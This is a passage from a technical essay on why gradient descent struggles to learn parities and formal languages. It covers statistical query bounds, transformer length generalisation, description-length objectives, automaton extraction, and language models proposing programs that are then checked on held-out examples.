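With a tolerance τ of 1/1000, about the accuracy of an average over a million examples, each query rules out fewer than a million parities. The learner needs at least 17 million queries to rule out all the parities with 10 hidden bits out of 100, and about 10²³ if 50 bits are hidden. Kearns proved that no learner can find an arbitrary parity of n bits with polynomially many queries if 1/τ is also polynomial. Choosing a different network doesn't help if the learner still receives only averages with this much error.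 *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks can express every parity perfectly, so the difficulty lies in finding the right parameters.

### A bound on the number of examples

Singhal and colleagues use statistical queries to bound the number of examples that a simplified form of SGD needs. Their learner draws fresh examples at every step and updates only one parameter. It also rounds each example's contribution to the gradient to b bits. Suppose that, for every one of N parities, the learner reaches an error of at most 25 percent with probability at least 5/6. Then the total number of examples q must be at least on the order of

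√N / 2ᵇ

The proof has three main steps:

1. Each example gives the learner only b bits. By a result of Vitaly Feldman and colleagues, about q × 2ᵇ statistical queries can replace the q examples, with each answer about as accurate as an average over q × 2ᵇ examples.
2. One more query compares the learner's predictions with the labels. The two agree at least 75 percent of the time if the labels come from the parity, and 50 percent of the time if they are coin tosses. The learner can therefore be used to tell parity labels from random ones.
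3. At this accuracy, each query can detect at most about q × 2ᵇ parities. All the queries together must cover N of them, so (q × 2ᵇ)² must be at least about N.

The table shows the resulting bound for three problems, ignoring the unknown constant factor.

| Hidden bits | Parities N | √N | Bound, 8-bit gradients | Bound, 32-bit gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 4.2 million | 16,000 | less than 1 |
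| 50 of 100 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹² | 74,000 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ | 5.2 × 10¹⁴⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁴⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴⁰ |

At 32-bit precision, the bound is trivial for 10 hidden bits, since any learner needs at least one example. It becomes meaningful at 50 hidden bits, but the 74,000 examples it requires are easy to collect. Only the larger problem is clearly infeasible. The bound therefore can't explain why the networks that Singhal and colleagues trained on 100,000 examples labelled 10-bit parities with about chance accuracy.

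Ordinary SGD also updates all the parameters at once, so each example reveals b bits for every parameter. With P parameters, the proof would have P × b in place of b, and the bound would be vacuous for any network of realistic size. I would read the proposition as showing how imprecise gradients limit a learner, not as a useful bound on SGD in practice.

Enumeration is also slow on this problem. For a fixed number k of hidden bits out of n, Singhal and colleagues estimate that the number of programs it has to test grows as a power of n, while SGD needs at least about n^(k/2) examples at fixed precision. Both exponents are proportional to k.

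### A fast method for the same problem

A different algorithm finds parities quickly. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i is in the hidden subset and 0 if it is not. Each labelled string then gives an equation in these unknowns, with sums that count only as odd (1) or even (0). Suppose there are three bits, and the strings 110, 011 and 111 have the labels 1, 1 and 0:

- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

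Adding the first equation to the third leaves s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the hidden bits are 1 and 3. This is Gaussian elimination, the usual school method for solving simultaneous equations. For 100 bits, 110 random examples determine the answer with a probability above 99.9 percent, and solving the equations takes about a million simple operations. Both figures are the same whether 10 bits are hidden or 50.

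The data therefore contain enough information, and a fast algorithm can extract it. Gradient descent fails because it averages over the examples, while elimination combines individual examples exactly. But elimination needs clean labels. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, an equation made by adding 50 examples is wrong almost half the time and so nearly useless. Statistical query learners tolerate this kind of noise much better.

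### Flat regions and wide networks

Furman and colleagues show that a model can be hard to train even without obvious bad local minima, so getting stuck in one may not be why gradient descent fails on parity. They study *tree tensor networks*, in which each node of a tree combines the outputs of the nodes below it by multiplying and adding. These networks can express any logical formula that uses each variable once, including every parity.

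Suppose the network can express the target exactly. Furman and colleagues prove that every local minimum whose parameters are as small as possible for the function they compute is then a global minimum. A computer has checked the proof of their main theorem. From any other setting that is not optimal, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising. However, gradient descent may take extremely long to find such a path, because the network also has very flat saddle points.

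For a parity of n bits, Furman and colleagues find a saddle point at a half-learned solution where, constant factors aside, moving the parameters by a small distance d lowers the loss by at most about d^(n/2). With 100 bits and a distance of 0.1, this is 10⁻⁵⁰. The known guarantees that gradient descent escapes saddle points in polynomial time don't apply here, because they require the loss to curve downwards in some direction, with a reduction proportional to d². Furman and colleagues suggest that such flat saddles are the reason hard targets are hard to learn, though they have worked out only the case of parity.

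A wider network can make the signal easier to find. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) compare the width a network needs to represent a parity with the width it needs to discover one. If the k relevant bits are already known, a number of units proportional to k is enough to represent the parity, however long the input is. They measure the width needed for discovery by counting how many substantially different features the units compute, since a thousand near-copies of one unit are no better than one.

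For a parity of k bits out of D, they find that this effective width multiplied by the number of fresh examples must be about D^(k−1), ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on k. The result applies to networks that start with non-negative weights, and it assumes that more examples reduce the error in the gradient in the usual way. With 4 hidden bits out of 100, the product is about a million. A network with an effective width of 100 would need about 10,000 examples, and one with an effective width of 1,000 would need about 1,000.

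At the extreme, a network can have a unit for every possible set of k − 1 bits. In this example there are 161,700 such sets, and the learner can find the target in a single round of gradient measurements. But the designer has then built the list of candidates into the network, and gradient descent only has to pick from it. Enumeration still takes many units, though it no longer takes much time. Most of the units are no longer needed after training.

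### Does the argument apply to real training?

In the statistical query model, an adversary can choose the worst possible error for each answer, whereas in real SGD the error comes from the random choice of examples. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) collects cases where this difference matters.

In one of them, the label is a copy of one of the d bits. If we write the bits as +1 and −1 and multiply each bit of an example by its label, the copied position always gives +1, while every other position gives +1 only half the time. With a million bits, 30 examples identify the right position with a probability above 99.9 percent. Ehsan Amid and Manfred Warmuth showed that SGD on a simple network also succeeds in a number of steps proportional to log d. But if the learner asks for whole vectors, such as gradients, and the tolerance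 limits only the length of the error vector, the adversary can put the entire error into the one position that matters. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the learner then needs at least τ²d/2 queries, which is 5,000 for a million bits and a tolerance of 0.1.

Real SGD can even learn parities on a network designed for the purpose. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon constructed networks on which SGD can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. Barzilai and Shamir call the architecture "extremely unnatural", because the training updates in effect run a computer program. The construction still rules out any theorem that SGD fails on parity for every network. Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues (2025), in *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata*, report a later result by Abbe and colleagues on when the statistical query model is accurate. SGD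 has the same power as statistical queries if its batches are large or its gradients are imprecise. But with small batches and precise gradients, individual examples can have effects that don't show up in any average.

Barzilai and Shamir therefore prove a limit for SGD without added noise. Their target function is the sine of a weighted sum of d inputs, which swings between positive and negative many times as the sum grows. A parity on bit strings can be written in the same form. They train a two-layer network with a small learning rate on one fresh example at a time. If d is large enough and the network's width is at most polynomial in d, the loss almost certainly stays extremely close to its starting value for at least e^(d^(1/3)) steps. For a million inputs, this is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³ steps.

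The proof shows that the weights behave almost like a random walk. The gradient carries so little information about the target that random variation between examples dominates every update. A random direction in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, so the network's weights fail to line up with the target's weights. I find this the most convincing evidence that the failure is real. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs rather than bits, so it does not strictly cover parity. It also depends on the type of network, and Abbe and Sandon's construction shows that this dependence is unavoidable.

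### Automata and the value of easy examples

The parity result carries over to finite automata. An automaton can compute the parity of any fixed subset of n bits by tracking its position in the string and whether it has seen an odd number of ones in the subset. Giapitzakis and colleagues note that 2n + 1 states are enough. The automata with 201 states therefore include one for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ parities of 100 bits, and no statistical query learner can learn them efficiently from random strings. This limit needs no unproved assumption, unlike Kearns and Valiant's earlier result, which covers every polynomial-time learner and not only those that use statistical queries, but relies on the security of certain codes.

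Giapitzakis and colleagues also find a difficulty that doesn't come from parity. They consider automata without accepting states, where the learner sees a starting state and a string and has to predict the final state. In their construction, each letter either swaps two particular states or does nothing, and coin tosses decide which. This gives a family of N! machines with N states. If two of these machines start in the same state and read the same random string of T letters, the probability that they finish in the same state differs from 1/N by at most

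(1 − 1/(2N))ᵀ

For 10 states, this difference falls below 1/10!, or about 1 in 3.6 million, after 295 letters. The final states then give almost no information about which machine produced them, and a statistical query learner needs either a superpolynomial number of queries or a superpolynomially small tolerance.

The difficulty disappears if the learner sees short strings. A one-letter string shows where that letter leads from the starting state, so a learner could work out the whole machine by trying each letter in each state. Long random strings combine many transitions, which obscures the individual ones.

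Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* that gradient descent can benefit from easy examples in a similar way. They study questions that require a chain of facts, some given in the input and some that the learner must already know. In their example, the input includes the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and the question is which day John plays. The learner must already know that a quarterback plays football. In the formal version, the input contains k permutations (reorderings) of N items, and the target applies them alternately with k hidden permutations that are the same for every input.

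If all the examples have the full length k, a statistical query learner needs a number of queries exponential in k, or an exponentially small tolerance. But if the data also include shorter chains, of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, gradient descent learns the task with time and data polynomial in N and k. The learner is a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It can learn the hidden permutations separately from chains of length 1. Each later layer then joins two chains from the previous layer, doubling the length, so a chain of length 8 needs four layers. The method works whether the short chains come first or all lengths are mixed together.

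This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the data are different. The shorter chains serve the same purpose as a characteristic sample, since they contain evidence for each part of the target separately. Somebody still has to provide them, and for many problems we don't know what the easy version would be. Sometimes the target already contains an easy part. Suppose the bits are +1 or −1 and the target is the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The first term gives gradient descent a signal for x₁, which then helps it find x₂, and x₂ helps it find x₃. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, there is no such sequence of signals, and the learner has to find all three bits together.

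### Is deep learning a search for programs?

Networks trained by gradient descent succeed on many problems that nobody knows how to solve by enumeration. Some researchers explain this by proposing that deep learning is a practical form of *program synthesis*, the search for a program that fits the data. On this view, gradient descent tends to find short programs made of simple, reusable parts. Solomonoff's predictor also favours short programs, but it has to go through all the alternatives, while gradient descent does not.

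The best evidence comes from networks whose inner workings researchers have studied. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113. Without being given the method, the network had learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle and to add the angles using trigonometric identities. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues had found something similar in an image classifier, which builds its car detector from other detectors, as a program is built from subroutines. The car detector combines the outputs of units that detect windows, car bodies and wheels.

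A 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues fits this view too. They trained the same kind of network on photographs with correct labels and with random labels. It fitted both sets, but with correct labels it also did well on new photographs. The size of the network can't explain the difference. Supporters of the program view argue that the correct labels have a short explanation, which training finds, while random labels can only be memorised. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the explanation has to be a program. A preference for smooth functions could produce the same result.

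Parity is a serious problem for the strongest form of the hypothesis. A program for 10-bit parity fits on one short line, so a search for short programs should select it over a long table of memorised examples. Ordinary networks memorise the examples instead, so gradient descent can't be a general method for finding the shortest program that fits the data. Furman and colleagues conclude more broadly that any explanation of deep learning that would work for every target must be wrong, because it would also apply to parity. A good explanation has to identify a property that practical problems have and parity lacks.

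A weaker form of the hypothesis avoids this objection. Gradient descent might find programs that it can build in stages, each of which reduces the loss. The chains of Wang and colleagues and the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ can be built this way, but parity cannot. On this account, a program's length matters less than whether a series of useful partial programs leads to it. This version seems more promising to me, and it would explain why gradient descent can be far faster than enumeration on some problems and no better on others. But the evidence so far comes from artificial tasks and a few networks that were unusually easy to analyse.

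The hypothesis also lacks a precise definition of a program inside a network. Two networks can give the same answers by different methods, such as calculation and table lookup, so the program can't just be the function the network computes. But one can gradually change the first network's parameters until they match the second's, and there is no obvious point at which one program becomes the other. Without a definition, nobody can measure the length of the program a network has learned, or prove that training favours shorter ones.

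## Testing whether a trained network has learned the concept

We can test a trained network's answers even without a definition of the program inside it. If the concept is an infinite language, the usual test of *length generalisation* is to train the network on strings up to one length and then compare its answers on longer strings with the exact rule. The two-state automaton for Even-b passes trivially because it applies the same table to strings of any length. A network that has only picked up regularities of short strings typically gets every string of the training lengths right, but its accuracy falls towards chance as the strings get longer.

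### Experiments on formal languages

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues ran this test with 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. They trained the networks on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They generated new strings throughout training, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure. Most tasks require an output string, such as the input written twice. The score is the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over the test lengths, for the best of several runs.

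The networks differed mainly in their memory. A *recurrent network* reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-length list of numbers, much as an automaton updates its state. An *LSTM* is a recurrent network with extra memory cells that can act as counters. A transformer processes all the symbols together and receives each symbol's position as additional numbers. Delétang and colleagues also gave some recurrent networks a stack, where they could access only the top item, or a tape, along which they could move back and forth.

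| Task | Chance | Recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all the bits | 50 | 100 | 100 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Simple arithmetic modulo 5 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 24 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | 50 | 62 | 61 | 62 | 100 | 100 |
| Write a string twice | 50 | 50 | 58 | 53 | 53 | 100 |
| Multiply binary numbers | 50 | 50 | 53 | 52 | 53 | 59 |

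A finite automaton's memory is enough for the first two tasks, and the recurrent networks solved both. Reversing a string takes a stack, and only networks with a stack or a tape could do it. The transformer doesn't fit this pattern well, because it failed on tasks that need only two or five states. Delétang and colleagues suspect it failed because the position numbers take new values on longer strings. The transformer's internal activity looked much the same at lengths 40 and 50 but completely different at length 150.

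The perfect scores on parity do not contradict the earlier hardness proofs, which concern hidden subsets of the bits in long random strings. In this task every bit counts, and one training string in 40 is a single symbol long, so the network gets the easy examples that help gradient descent. A recurrent network also uses the same weights at every step, so it has to learn only one small transition table. When Delétang and colleagues plotted the internal states of a recurrent network trained on parity, they found four clusters, one for each combination of the answer so far and the last symbol. The network had in effect built an automaton with four states, although two are enough for parity.

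They counted a score of 90 percent as success, which falls well short of identifying a concept. Even on some tasks where networks met this threshold, accuracy declined slightly as inputs got longer, because small numerical errors add up over many steps.

Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, pointed out that automata theory is about accepting and rejecting strings, not producing output. They therefore trained networks to label strings as in or out of 18 languages. Each network saw 10,000 labelled strings of up to 40 symbols. They made strings outside the language by choosing random symbols or by making a few random edits to a member, so the data included many near misses. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best of 40 networks of each type on 5,010 strings of up to 500 symbols.

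| Language | Transformer | Recurrent | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd number of ones | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 01 repeated any number of times | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| More ones than zeros | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Two kinds of brackets, nested at most three deep | 82 | 100 | 98 |
| Moves around a ring, then the final position | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| A string, a marker and the same string again | 86 | 95 | 95 |

The only non-regular language on which any network was perfect was "more ones than zeros". Success also depended on luck. In separate runs that used only short strings to decide when to stop training, the LSTMs averaged 90 percent on parity and the simple recurrent networks averaged 71 percent.

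In the ring language, each string lists moves around a ring of five positions and ends with the position reached. All three types of network had trouble with strings that had the right format but the wrong final position. Such strings were a small part of the test, so a network could score 93 percent without reliably tracking the position. Larger networks, more data and more near misses did not solve the problem. Recurrent networks scored 100 percent on a similar task in the experiments of Delétang and colleagues, where the network had to output the position itself. Butoi and colleagues also found that the transformer did worst on strings one or two edits away from a member, even though its training data contained many of them. A test that uses only random strings would miss most of these errors.

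Researchers still set different standards for passing. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) describes a stricter test than a 90 percent average. It trains transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and counts a success only if accuracy stays close to its training level on strings of more than 100. The network must output the automaton's current state after each symbol, and a separator between symbols prevents it from determining the state from the last symbol alone.

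### Predicting where transformers fail

More data and larger models don't reliably help networks handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could handle 60-digit ones.

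According to the *C-RASP hypothesis*, the best current predictor for transformers, they generalise to longer strings on exactly those languages that some C-RASP program defines. C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs can count how many positions so far meet some condition, and can add, subtract and compare such counts. For example, a program can check brackets nested at most four deep by verifying that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones stays between 0 and 4 and ends at 0. A C-RASP program can also define "more ones than zeros", but not parity.

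A restricted form of parity seemed to refute the hypothesis. A string belongs to this language if its number of *a*'s is even and at most 2k. A C-RASP program can recognise the language by listing the cases, "the count is 0, or 2, or 4" and so on up to 2k, yet transformers fail to generalise on it even when the limit is about 50. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain this failure by the length of the program. For two restricted versions of C-RASP, they prove that the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in the program's length, improving on an earlier doubly exponential bound. The program for restricted parity has k + 1 cases, so the bound is exponential in k. A program for the rule "more than k *a*'s" needs only the digits of k, so its bound is polynomial in k. In their experiments, transformers generalised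 almost perfectly on this counting rule and failed on restricted parity.

The explanation fits the results but doesn't prove that transformers must fail, because the bound is only an upper limit. The theorem's learner also works by enumeration, testing every program up to a given size, so the bound describes how much information the data must contain, and gradient descent could need more.

### When training moves away from the exact solution

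A network can fail either because the search missed a good setting of the weights or because the *objective*, the quantity that training is meant to minimise, is lower for a wrong setting than for the right one. In the second case, a better search would not help. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, distinguished the two causes by comparing trained networks with one they built by hand.

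Each string in their language is some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. They set the weights of a tiny LSTM so that one memory cell goes up by 1 for each *a* and down by 1 for each *b*. The network predicts the next symbol, and predicts the end of the string when the cell returns to 0. It is correct for any number of *a*'s, as long as the computer can store the count. With ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the counter would stop increasing at about 16.8 million.

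They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the random starting weights and the usual precautions against memorising. The best network had seen at most 21 *a*'s in training. It handled every string with up to 72 *a*'s, but at 73 it began to accept strings with one *b* too few, because its counter gradually lost part of the count. On strings with up to 1,500 *a*'s, it got 77.3 percent of the predictable symbols right.

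The next table compares the two networks under different objectives, where lower is better. The standard penalties L1 and L2 add up the absolute values and the squares of the weights, respectively. Each figure is the lowest value that Lan and colleagues found immediately around the network.

| Objective | Hand-built network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
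| With L1 penalty (strength 0.1) | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2 penalty (strength 0.1) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Prediction error does not distinguish the networks because the strings on which they differ almost never occur. The training strings came from a process that adds another *a* and *b* with probability 0.7 each time, so only about one string in 200 billion has 73 or more *a*'s. A network can also lower its training error slightly by matching accidental frequencies in the sample. Another network, trained without a penalty or early stopping, reached an error of 0.357, just below the exact network's, but its test accuracy was only 65 percent.

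The L1 and L2 penalties make the problem worse. The hand-built network uses weights of 127 to keep its counter from leaking, and each of them adds 127² = 16,129 to the L2 penalty before scaling.

*Description length*, a different measure of simplicity, is the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to write down the data using the network's predictions. The second number is the usual prediction error, added up over the data. The total is essentially Horning's score for grammars on a logarithmic scale, where a prior of 2⁻²³ becomes 23 bits.

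Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and count the bits needed to encode its numerator and denominator. Under their code, 127 takes about 19 bits and 1/10 about 13. The weight 0.02234 is smaller than either, but it takes about 57 bits because its fraction is 1117/50,000. A small weight with many digits can store a lot of memorised detail, yet L1 and L2 regularisation barely penalise it.

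Only description length ranked the exact network first. Lan and colleagues caution that they examined only two random directions around each network, so elsewhere there might be an incorrect network that scores better under description length, or an exact one that scores better under L1 or L2.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, ran a more direct test on six languages by starting training from an exact network and checking whether it stayed exact. In their main experiment, they trained with a *genetic algorithm*, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with the best scores. The table shows the percentage by which the final network's test error exceeded the lowest possible value.

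| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*'s, then equally many *b*'s | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Two kinds of brackets | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| A fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

Minimizing description length worked best, but for two kinds of brackets it shrank the network from 579 bits to 327 and lost some accuracy. The number of bits needed to encode a given network is fixed, while the number needed to encode its errors grows with the data, so a larger sample should make such a trade less attractive.

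Gradient descent also moved away from the exact solutions, though not far, on the three languages where Abudy and colleagues could test it. For the language with one kind of bracket, the excess error rose from 0.8 percent to 1.0 percent without a penalty, 5.0 percent with L1 and 4.4 percent with L2. I find the result without a penalty the most informative, because the other two could be due to penalties that were too strong. It suggests that even a search that found the exact rule would not keep it, because something else fits the sample slightly better.

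Description length is a better objective, but gradient descent can't minimise it, because the number of bits jumps when a weight changes slightly and so has no useful gradient. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) instead used a genetic algorithm, with 125,000 networks at a time for 25,000 generations. From 500 strings of *a*'s followed by equally many *b*'s, it found a network with a single counting unit. The network is so small that they could trace every unit's value by hand and prove its predictions correct, to within one part in a million, for strings of every length. They also proved that another network, trained on 400 pairs of numbers up to 20, correctly adds binary numbers of any size. None of the standard recurrent networks they trained for comparison was perfect on these tasks.

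The search failed when there were two kinds of brackets. Lan and colleagues had built a correct network by hand, with a total description length of 147,804 bits, but the genetic algorithm stopped at a wrong one with 148,497. The objective ranked the two networks correctly, but the search never reached the better one. Lan and colleagues suggest that a half-built stack may be useless, so that no series of small improvements leads to a complete one. Gradient descent has the same kind of trouble with parity. The genetic search also takes a lot of computation. Each run of Abudy and colleagues' genetic algorithm used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, while their gradient descent experiments took less than an hour on a personal computer.

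### Extracting an automaton

Few networks are small enough to trace by hand. For a larger one, a researcher can try to extract an automaton that behaves the same way and study that instead. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) do this in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They use Angluin's L* algorithm with the trained network as the teacher, and answer each membership query by running the network on the string.

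Equivalence questions are the main difficulty, because nobody has a list of the strings on which the network and the proposed automaton differ. Weiss and colleagues divide the network's possible internal states into finitely many regions and treat each region as one state of a second, approximate automaton. They then look for a string on which the two automata disagree and run the network on it:

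1. If the network contradicts L*'s proposal, the string is a counterexample, and L* continues with it.
2. If the network agrees with the proposal, the regions were too coarse. The algorithm splits one and compares again.

The method produces accurate automata even for networks with large internal states. Weiss and colleagues also used it to find short strings that some networks with perfect test scores labelled wrongly.

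Extraction works best if the network behaves like a small automaton, which an LSTM that counts does not. To agree with Lan and colleagues' trained network on strings with up to 72 *a*'s, an automaton needs at least 146 states, and it would be hard to tell from its table that the network is counting. The procedure can also stop too early if the coarse regions happen to agree with a wrong proposal. If the extracted automaton matches the intended rule, one can prove that the two are equivalent, because automata are easy to compare. But the proof covers only the automaton, and the network may still differ from it on an untested string.

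For language models, which assign probabilities to strings, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes *weighted automata*, which give each string a number instead of a yes or no. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) uses only recorded behaviour, not the network's internals. It builds small finite-state machines from the logs of language models that carry out tasks step by step, using only positive examples. The machines take milliseconds to build and help to predict the next step or a coming failure, which is useful for monitoring, but they can't show what the model would do in situations the logs don't contain.

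### What a finite test can establish

A network that has passed every test so far may still be wrong, just like a guess in Gold's model that fits all the data so far. The network may be right on every string of up to 500 symbols and wrong on a string of 501 symbols. No finite number of correct answers can rule out an error on an untested string without a further assumption about the network.

Random testing puts an upper bound on a network's error rate for strings from the same source as the test strings. If a network labels all 5,010 of Butoi and colleagues' test strings correctly, its error rate on strings from that source is below 0.1 percent with 99 percent confidence. If the network was chosen as the best of 40, the bound rises to about 0.17 percent. Neither bound applies to strings longer than those in the test.

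Proving exact correctness by testing requires a limit on the complexity of both the rule and the network. For example, if two automata with 10 states each accept different languages, they must disagree on some string of at most 18 symbols. Over two letters there are only 524,287 such strings, so a computer can check them all. A recurrent network on a real computer is also a finite automaton, but the limit on its number of states is too large to be useful in practice. Even Lan and colleagues' tiny LSTM stores six numbers between steps. At 32 bits each, these numbers allow 2¹⁹² states, so the guarantee would require testing strings of more than 10⁵⁷ symbols.

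Yang and colleagues prove similar limits for transformers. If a transformer rounds all its numbers to a fixed precision, testing every string up to some computable length is enough, but that length can be exponential in the transformer's size. With p bits of precision, a one-layer transformer can accept exactly the strings with at least 2ᵖ *a*'s. With 32 bits, only a string with more than 4 billion *a*'s would distinguish this transformer from a network that rejects everything.

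If the transformer does not round in its attention step, where it combines information from all earlier positions, no computable test length exists, even with two layers. To prove this, Yang and colleagues turn any equation in whole numbers into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its symbols solve the equation. Multiplication is the hard part. To verify that x times y is z, the program requires y blocks, each with x copies of the symbol for z, and compares running counts to check that the blocks are equal. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string. A computable test length would therefore let us decide whether any equation has a solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do this. For the same reason, no algorithm can answer every equivalence question about these transformers, even when the proposed automaton rejects every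 string.

Thomas Chen and colleagues had already connected such test lengths with finite identification, Gold's stricter criterion, under which the learner must announce its final answer. They showed that a computable test length exists exactly when a learner that knows a limit on the target's size can do this. For two-layer transformers of this kind, a learner that knows the size limit and sees every string correctly labeled, in order of length, still cannot always tell when it has seen enough to give its final answer.

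## Using a trained model to propose hypotheses for checking

Enumeration needs few examples but a long search, while gradient descent is fast but can miss a short rule such as parity. Singhal and colleagues combine the two. They take a language model that gradient descent has already trained on text and code, and use it to choose which programs to test. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the labelled examples into a training half and a validation half.
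2. Give the language model the training half and ask for a short Python function that reproduces the labels.
3. Repeat the request several times, and discard duplicates and programs that fail to run.
4. Run each remaining program on the validation half and keep the one with the fewest errors.

The language model's parameters stay fixed throughout, and the model receives no information about the validation half. The result is an ordinary program that people can read and run on inputs of any length it can handle.

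### The number of proposals

Suppose the target is a program of L symbols from an alphabet Σ. A random string of L symbols has a chance of 1 in |Σ|ᴸ of being that program, so random guessing takes about |Σ|ᴸ attempts, much like enumeration. Now let p be the probability that a single proposal from the language model is good, meaning that its error is at most some chosen ε. If the proposals are independent, the probability that k of them are all bad is (1 − p)ᵏ. To keep this below a small number η, the learner needs

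k ≥ ln η / ln(1 − p)

For small p, the number of proposals needed is about ln(1/η)/p, so the search shrinks from |Σ|ᴸ candidates to about 1/p. With p = 0.1, 51 proposals have a 99.5 percent chance of including a good one, whereas enumeration might have to test 10²⁰ candidates to find a 20-symbol program.

However, p depends on the target, the examples and the language model, and nobody knows it in advance. If p is one in a million, the same confidence takes about 5.3 million proposals, and if p is zero, no number of proposals is enough.

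The learner also has to recognise a good proposal. Singhal and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the chosen program exceeds ε by at most

2√(ln(4k/δ) / (2m))

where m is the number of validation examples and k is large enough for η = δ/2. For 51 proposals, 100 validation examples and δ = 1 percent, this is 45 percentage points, which is almost no guarantee. The position is much better if the chosen program makes no validation errors, because the PAC calculation for a finite class then applies, with the proposals as the class. With five proposals, 125 validation examples are enough for an error of at most 5 percent with 99 percent confidence, compared with about 1,150 examples for enumeration.

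### Thirteen tasks

Singhal and colleagues tested the method on 13 yes-or-no rules, with 200 labelled examples of each, inputs of length 100 and at most five proposals. Half of the examples satisfied the rule, so guessing would label about 50 percent correctly. The table shows the percentage of new examples each method labelled correctly, rounded to whole numbers.

The first column gives the best of six networks, which were three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, each trained once from scratch and once from its pretrained state. The other columns use GPT-5-Thinking, an OpenAI model from 2025. In the second column it labels new inputs directly, and in the last two it proposes programs. "Tools" means it can write and run code before it answers.

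| Rule | Best trained network | Direct labels, tools | Programs, no tools | Programs, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 52 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity of the first half | 51 | 88 | 51 | 100 |
| Parity of 3 hidden bits | 54 | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| Parity of 10 hidden bits | 51 | 79 | 50 | 100 |
| Contains a fixed pattern | 62 | 51 | 78 | 100 |
| Contains a second pattern | 59 | 51 | 65 | 100 |
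| Palindrome | 52 | 91 | 50 | 100 |
| Two kinds of balanced brackets | 53 | 59 | 80 | 100 |
| Parity after one step of a cellular automaton | 51 | 46 | 50 | 100 |
| Prime number | 59 | 62 | 53 | 100 |
| Prime number after adding 47 | 60 | 56 | 64 | 81 |
| Graph with many separate parts | 66 | 51 | 51 | 97 |
| Parity of the SHA-256 code | 51 | 46 | 50 | 50 |

The best configuration scored 100 percent on ten tasks and 80.6 percent on shifted primality. It did no better than chance on SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 random-looking bits. If p had been 0.1 on each of the ten solved tasks, five proposals per task would have solved all ten about once in 7,500 attempts, so p must have been much higher on these rules. Google's 2026 model Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100 percent on eight tasks but only 53 percent on the cellular automaton.

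The trained networks stayed near chance on every parity task, and more data didn't help. After training on 100,000 examples of ten-bit parity, the smaller network labelled only 50.7 percent of new examples correctly.

The programs also did better on longer inputs. When all the training examples had length 10, the programs for three-bit parity and pattern matching still worked perfectly at length 100, while the trained networks' accuracy fell to about chance.

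Tools made the largest difference. The hidden bits in ten-bit parity are chosen at random, so the model could not have known the answer beforehand. Its log shows that it found them by solving linear equations, which is the fast method for parity. Without tools, accuracy fell to 50 percent.

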